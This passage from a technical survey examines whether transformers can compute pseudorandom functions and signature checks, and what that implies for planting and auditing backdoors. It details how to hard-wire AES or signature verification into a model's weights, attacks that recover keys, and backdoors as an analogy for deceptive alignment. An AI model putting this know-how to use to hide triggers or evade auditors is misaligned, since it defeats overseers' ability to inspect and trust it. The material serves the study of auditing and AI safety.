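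A model may also fail to learn a function that it could compute. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. Those trained only on the final answer did no better than chance at any length. When training also included labels for intermediate results, the accuracy of a model with a causal mask fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept accuracy near perfect up to about 200 bits, and adding n pause tokens to the masked model worked even better. Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained on majority trees with 27 leaves were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a network given only the number of 1s. Adding labels for the subtrees raised the transformers' accuracy to nearly 100%.

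### When a transformer can compute a pseudorandom function

The padding theorems show that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially many padding tokens can compute every function in TC0. These transformers can therefore compute strong pseudorandom functions if TC0 contains them, as it does if factoring is hard. Membership in TC0 alone would not show this, since a model that always outputs 0 is in TC0 too.

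The key places a condition on uniformity. In a uniform family, an efficient algorithm computes the parameters from n alone, so an attacker could run it and read off any key they contain. The key also has to grow with n, which rules out storing it in one fixed set of parameters. There are two ways to meet these conditions:

- The parameters for each n may be arbitrary, and so may contain a random key. London and Kanade's theorem has a nonuniform version that allows this, with the keyed circuit stored in the position encodings.
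- The key can be part of the input. The Naor-Reingold function then needs only multiplication of many numbers and division, both of which are in uniform TC0, as long as the key includes the stored powers of g. The fixed transformer of Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper can therefore compute it with enough padding.

Their 2022 paper also shows that, for any fixed depth, one transformer can evaluate every threshold circuit of that depth if the circuit's description is part of its input. A hidden prompt could therefore supply a pseudorandom function to a model whose weights do not contain one.

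Without padding, no known theorem shows that a transformer with logarithmic precision and width can compute a strong pseudorandom function of its whole input. London and Kanade's construction implies that it can compute one on a small part of the input, although they do not discuss this. Suppose the circuit for F_K on m bits has at most m^5 gates and wires. A model with n = 2m^5 input tokens can apply the circuit to the first m tokens and use the later positions as padding, ignoring the tokens there. Like Kharitonov's function, the function this model computes is easy to tell from a random function but hard to predict. With n = 200,000, however, m is only 10, so the argument is of little use for inputs of practical length.

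### Reasoning steps, loops and tools

All these bounds apply to a single pass through the model. A language model produces one token per pass, appends it to the input and runs again. With chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens before the answer, so each pass can build on earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem explicitly excludes this case.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with constant precision and logarithmic width can use T intermediate steps to compute any function that has a circuit with T gates. Roughly, the model can use one step per gate, reading the gate's inputs from earlier tokens and writing its output as a new token. Polynomially many steps are therefore enough for every polynomial-size circuit, of any depth.

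Kolaitis and Sengupta list how the class grows with the number of steps. The last three rows are for averaging hard attention, and the first two of these are also for logarithmic precision.

| Intermediate steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| of order log n | still only AC0 with constant precision, or TC0 with logarithmic precision |
| of order n | every linear-time function, and nothing beyond quadratic time |
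| polynomial | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited (with unlimited precision) | anything a Turing machine can compute |

Logarithmically many steps add no computational power because there are few enough possible transcripts for a circuit to check them all in parallel. If the model outputs 10 tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possibilities. The circuit tests whether every token in each transcript is what the model would have output at that point, then uses the transcript that passes.

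The result for polynomially many steps comes from simulating a Turing machine, a standard model of computation in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each generated token records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step at that position, and retrieves the symbol written there. If the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, the sum is 1, so the transformer retrieves the symbol written on the last visit to cell 1.

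A model can also gain depth by looping, or passing its lists through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Svete and colleagues proved that padded constant-precision transformers that loop about log n times can compute exactly the functions in uniform AC1, the class computed by AC0-style circuits whose depth grows like log n. Since AC1 contains TC0, these transformers can compute the same pseudorandom functions when their input includes the key.

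A bound on one pass therefore does not apply to a system that writes long reasoning or calls tools. A model that can run a program only has to write the call and copy the result. However, both long reasoning and tool calls may leave evidence. If a model computes a pseudorandom function step by step in its visible reasoning, anyone who reads the text sees the intermediate values, which may reveal the key.

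### Which kinds of hiding fit in which transformers

A constant-precision transformer without long reasoning cannot compute a strong pseudorandom function on long enough inputs, even with any polynomial amount of padding. The function it computes is in AC0, so the two-query test can distinguish it from a random function. This result assumes that sums too large to represent are set to the largest representable number. If sums wrap around instead, the upper bound is ACC0, which contains AC0[2] and therefore, under the assumptions described earlier, strong pseudorandom functions against polynomial-time attackers.

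Padded transformers with constant precision can check signatures, because a 3-CNF can perform the check and these transformers compute all of AC0. The Lamport check with 25.6 million gates becomes a 3-CNF with up to 77 million clauses. Each clause needs up to five padding tokens, for its three incoming wires, its gate and the wire to the final AND, so the check needs up to about 384 million padding tokens. That is only about 15 tokens for each of the roughly 26 million bits of signature and transcript in the input.

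The model can even do without padding, because the transcript already provides a position for every gate. The following construction is a derivation from the same techniques:

1. Arrange the input as the message, the original signature and then the value of each gate in the order of computation.
2. In the first layer, let each gate's token use two attention computations in parallel to fetch the values of the gate's inputs. The feed-forward network then tests whether the stored value is correct.
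3. In the second layer, let the last token, which holds the output gate's value, look for any failed test. The model accepts if there is none and the output is 1.

The position encodings contain the wiring and the verification key, so logarithmic width and constant precision are enough.

The table combines these results. The first four rows assume logarithmic width, a fixed number of layers and sums capped at the largest representable number. Parameters may depend on n in any way, so they can contain keys.

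| Transformer | Functions it computes | Strong pseudorandom function | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant precision, no padding | part of AC0 | impossible | possible if one-way functions exist |
| Constant precision, polynomial padding | exactly AC0 | impossible | possible if one-way functions exist |
| Logarithmic precision, no padding | within TC0, including majority | not known for the whole input | possible if one-way functions exist |
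| Logarithmic precision, polynomial padding | exactly TC0 | possible if factoring or a similar problem is hard | possible if one-way functions exist |
| Constant precision, polynomially many reasoning steps | all polynomial-size circuits | possible if one-way functions exist | possible if one-way functions exist |

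## From a circuit class to one trained model

A circuit class describes how circuits grow as inputs get longer, but an auditor examines one model of fixed size, produced by one training process. The class alone does not determine whether this model is large enough to contain a cryptographic function, or whether training would ever produce one. Size does not rule out ciphers, hash functions or hash-based signatures. But training on examples cannot reproduce a pseudorandom function without access to its key, so a model's origin matters as much as its size.

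### Published gate counts

Cryptographers publish Boolean circuits for standard functions so that several parties can compute jointly on data they keep secret from one another. One collection, *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, includes AES-128, a cipher used in practice as a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, and SHA-256, a hash function that can serve as a one-way function. It also covers the arithmetic that neural networks use. In the table, AND-depth is the largest number of AND gates on any path through the circuit.

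| Function | AND | XOR | NOT | Total | AND-depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 6,400 | 28,176 | 2,087 | 36,663 | 60 |
| SHA-256, one block | 22,573 | 110,644 | 1,856 | 135,073 | 1,607 |
| 64-bit floating-point addition | 5,385 | 8,190 | 2,062 | 15,637 | 235 |
| 64-bit floating-point multiplication | 19,626 | 21,947 | 3,326 | 44,899 | 129 |

These counts are upper bounds, because a better design may need fewer gates. An older SHA-256 circuit in *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE* has 90,825 AND gates, four times as many.

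The number of gates needed to check a signature depends on the scheme. Checking a Lamport signature on a 256-bit message, with SHA-256 as the one-way function, takes 256 evaluations of SHA-256, or about 35 million gates. Signatures based on elliptic curves are much shorter but take far more gates to check. *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit of 10 billion gates for checking a different kind of elliptic-curve proof, and estimates that multiplying one curve point by a number takes about a fifth of that. ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, needs two such multiplications, which suggests roughly 4 billion gates.

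### Fitting the circuit into a network

A network of ReLU units can compute these gates. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) is their AND, and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is their XOR. Negation needs no unit, because the next unit can use 1 − a. At one unit per AND and two per XOR, AES-128 takes 6,400 + 2 × 28,176 = 62,752 units. Each unit has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has about 250,000 nonzero parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024 that is small by current standards, has about 7.5 billion parameters, so AES would use about 0.003% of them.

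SHA-256 takes about a million parameters by the same count. Lamport's check runs 256 hashes, but they can share these parameters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and can run the hashes side by side. ECDSA would need more than 20 billion parameters if each gate had its own units, which is more than the whole model has. A signer could avoid this by adding the intermediate results of the roughly 512 rounds of curve arithmetic to the signature. Each position would then check one round, and the positions could share about 50 million parameters.

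Depth is a tighter limit than size. Shamir's *Deep Neural Cryptography* describes a shallower way to build AES. The cipher's main component is the S-box, a fixed table that maps 8 bits to 8 bits. One hidden layer of 1,024 units can compute it, with 128 units for each output bit. If that layer also performs the fixed multiplications that follow the S-box, two more layers can combine the results by XOR. Each round then takes three layers, so the ten rounds of AES take about 30, nearly all of a 32-layer model.

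SHA-256 has 1,607 AND gates in sequence, so it does not fit into a few dozen layers this way. The signer can again help by including the hash's internal values after each of its 64 rounds, which shortens the longest chain to about 25 AND gates but lengthens the input. A model could also compute the hash over many reasoning steps, but a reader might notice the computation.

AES runs quickly as a neural network. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) implements AES as a ReLU network, and the benchmarks published with it compare this network with language models. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds to process 2,048 tokens, while the AES network processed a similar amount of data in 6.18 milliseconds, about 290 times faster. The benchmark ran AES as a separate network, so it does not show that the cipher would fit unnoticed among a language model's existing weights.

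The gate counts also show that such a network is wasteful. Multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes more gates than encrypting a block with AES. Language models mostly use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits, but a ReLU network still uses an entire number to represent each bit of the cipher.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

Circuits receive bits, while many networks accept any real number, which can break a construction that is secure on bits. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on the string 101 and 0 on every other 3-bit string. An auditor limited to bits cannot feasibly find the secret string in a similar 128-bit unit, but Shamir shows that 128 queries are enough with real numbers. In each query, the auditor sets every input to 0.5 and then raises one input by 128. The output is positive if the secret string has a 1 at that position, and 0 otherwise.

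Gerault and colleagues broke the straightforward AES network with a related attack. They changed input bits slightly, checked whether the output changed, and recovered the full 128-bit key every time. They then added a few layers that force the output to 0 whenever any input is too far from both 0 and 1. The same layers protect a signature check, which an attacker might otherwise pass by submitting fractional values in place of the signature's bits.

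The proof that these layers work assumes exact real numbers. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) identifies an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Kim and Lee used this value to recover the first round key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries in each of four common number formats. Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 blocks this attack, but whether the whole construction is secure at finite precision remains open.

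Someone who plants a backdoor therefore has to secure the network's arithmetic as well as the cryptography. An outside auditor of a text model can send only tokens, so these attacks matter most for models with numerical inputs such as images, and for auditors who can set a model's internal values directly.

### Why training on examples does not find a key

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error on examples. If it runs for polynomially many steps, it is an efficient learning algorithm, and no such algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. This result holds whatever form the learner's prediction takes, so it covers networks of every architecture. Servedio distinguishes this kind of result from weaker ones that apply only when the learner must express its prediction in a particular form.

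Experience with AES is consistent with this. According to Shamir, researchers have repeatedly tried to teach networks AES by training them on pairs of inputs and outputs, and have always failed. The networks memorized the training pairs but could not encrypt new inputs.

The gradient itself shows what goes wrong. Let h be the network, f the target function and w one of the weights, and write g(x) for the rate at which h(x) changes with w. If the loss is the average of (h(x) − f(x))², its derivative with respect to w is

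2 · average of h(x)g(x) − 2 · average of f(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on f, so the target affects training only through its correlation with functions like g, which come from the network. For a pseudorandom f, any efficiently computable g has nearly the same correlation with f as with random labels, so the gradient contains no usable information about the key.

For parities, the same conclusion needs no cryptographic assumption. If f is the parity of a secret subset S of the n input bits, the average of f(x)g(x) is the Fourier coefficient of g at S. When g is between −1 and 1, the squares of its 2^n coefficients add up to at most 1, so for a random S the coefficient is typically no larger than 2^(−n/2). For n = 100, this is about 10^(−15). An average estimated from m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting the correlation would take about 2^100 examples.

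### Statistical queries and their limits

Kearns turned this observation into a general model of learning in the 1990s. In the statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average, to within a stated tolerance, instead of individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient methods that work with approximate gradients are statistical-query algorithms, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn parities.

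Learning a parity gets harder as it includes more bits. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning a parity of k out of d bits takes on the order of d^k statistical queries, which corresponds to about d^(k−1) examples. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for k = 3 and 10^18 for k = 10. The paper reports a similar bound on the number of training steps for certain fully connected networks. Researchers have conjectured this bound in general and proved it under specific assumptions.

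A large enough network can compute any parity, so if parities are hard to learn, networks are too. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses this to prove that gradient descent on the full training set cannot learn every ReLU network of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps. The theorem guarantees only that some of these networks are hard to learn, and most may still be easy. London and Kanade's parity experiments showed the same gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) discusses earlier work that traced the difficulty to strong oscillations in the loss near some of the key parameters.

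These bounds do not cover every way of training a network. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, easily finds a parity from noiseless examples because it uses each example exactly, whereas a statistical query returns only an approximate average. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, also computes its updates from individual examples or small batches. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the statistical-query bounds therefore do not apply to it directly. Stochastic gradient descent can even learn every parity if the network is contrived so that training carries out Gaussian elimination.

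*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the link between these bounds and practical training a heuristic and cites problems where it gives the wrong prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds that the bounds fit best when training follows the exact average gradient with random noise added. Still, there is strong experimental evidence that standard gradient methods fail on parities when the input is even moderately long.

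The parity results are unconditional but restrict only certain algorithms. The result for pseudorandom functions needs an assumption, but it applies to every architecture, however contrived, because the whole training run is still an efficient algorithm.

### Training data that shows the steps

Intermediate results in the training data can make a hard function easy to learn. For example, if the function is the parity of ten secret bits out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of bits. If each training example also lists the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, and so on, the first step has only 4,950 candidate pairs, and each later step adds one bit to a parity already listed.

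*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from data that includes written intermediate steps. Training then removes the steps, and the model learns to give the parity directly. An auditor who saw only the final model would have no written reasoning to examine.

For a keyed function, though, writing out the steps usually requires the key. The result therefore describes another way to plant such a function in a model, and it does not show that a model would learn one from ordinary data.

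### Planted and trained behavior

Someone who holds a key and controls the weights doesn't depend on what gradient descent can find. They can write the circuit into the network by hand, as Gerault and colleagues did. They can also choose the random numbers that start the training, or supply examples with worked steps. This person could be a vendor, a dishonest employee or an intruder. An AI system with the same access could generate a key just as easily.

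Behavior that arises in training has to come from the data, the loss and the random initial weights. The argument from pseudorandom functions shows that training can't learn a particular key from examples alone. Training might still produce some unpredictable function of its own, perhaps from the random initial weights. But that function would have to survive training, and a loss that rewards correct answers gives no obvious reason to keep it.

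Signature checks differ because they contain no secret. Public verification keys and the code for using them appear in ordinary text. A model that can run programs could in principle come to treat messages with one institution's valid signature differently, without anyone planting the behavior. An auditor who can't sign such messages couldn't trigger the behavior, though the model's call to the checking program might reveal it.

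Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and to stop cooperating otherwise. The clean function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function to the deceptive model, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model doesn't cooperate. They also explain that the analogy is limited, because the attacker in their game must make a backdoor work for a randomly drawn trigger, whereas the inputs on which a trained model misbehaves depend on its architecture and data.

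This weakens defenses based on learning. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, a defender who trains another model to predict its behavior may reproduce the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which would look for the part of the model that detects whether it is in training, but few such defenses exist.

### What the theorems mean for auditors

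There is disagreement about whether the hardness theorems matter for audits of trained models. One view is that they limit every general auditing method, because a method guaranteed to find hidden behavior in any model would also have to find planted backdoors, and signatures and obfuscation prevent this. That argument is sound for guarantees that cover all models, including those from an untrusted supplier, but it is weak evidence of how often an audit would fail on models that nobody tampered with.

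The opposing view is that ordinary training does not produce cryptographic structure, so ordinary models are easier to audit. The failed attempts to learn AES and the results on parities support the premise. So does Kaneko's theorem that an attacker who works only through training labels cannot install a trigger test that no efficient algorithm can learn. The conclusion is less certain, because a model can be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

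Christiano and colleagues accept part of each view. They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction with an indistinguishability obfuscator, but "much more plausible" that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer networks that nobody tried to disguise. But an auditor of a model trained in-house may have the training data and a full record of the training process, while the defender in their game has neither. In their construction, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer on the suspicious input and see that the model's answer differs. They call for new versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was produced.

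To show that the theorems matter in practice for planted backdoors, someone would have to hide a backdoor in a full-size language model that independent auditors could not find even with access to the weights. The AES networks are a step towards this, but the attack by Kim and Lee shows how easily an implementation can lack the security proved for its design. To extend the pessimistic view to untampered models, researchers would need an example of hidden behavior that arose from training alone and that auditors could not find even with the weights and the training data.

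To support the optimistic view, auditors would instead have to reliably find, in blind tests, behavior that training produced and that nobody designed to be found. The method for recovering trigger phrases from fine-tuned weights is encouraging, but a fixed phrase is easy to find. A proof would also have to cover stochastic gradient descent as developers use it, including on training data with worked steps, which existing lower bounds for parities do not cover.
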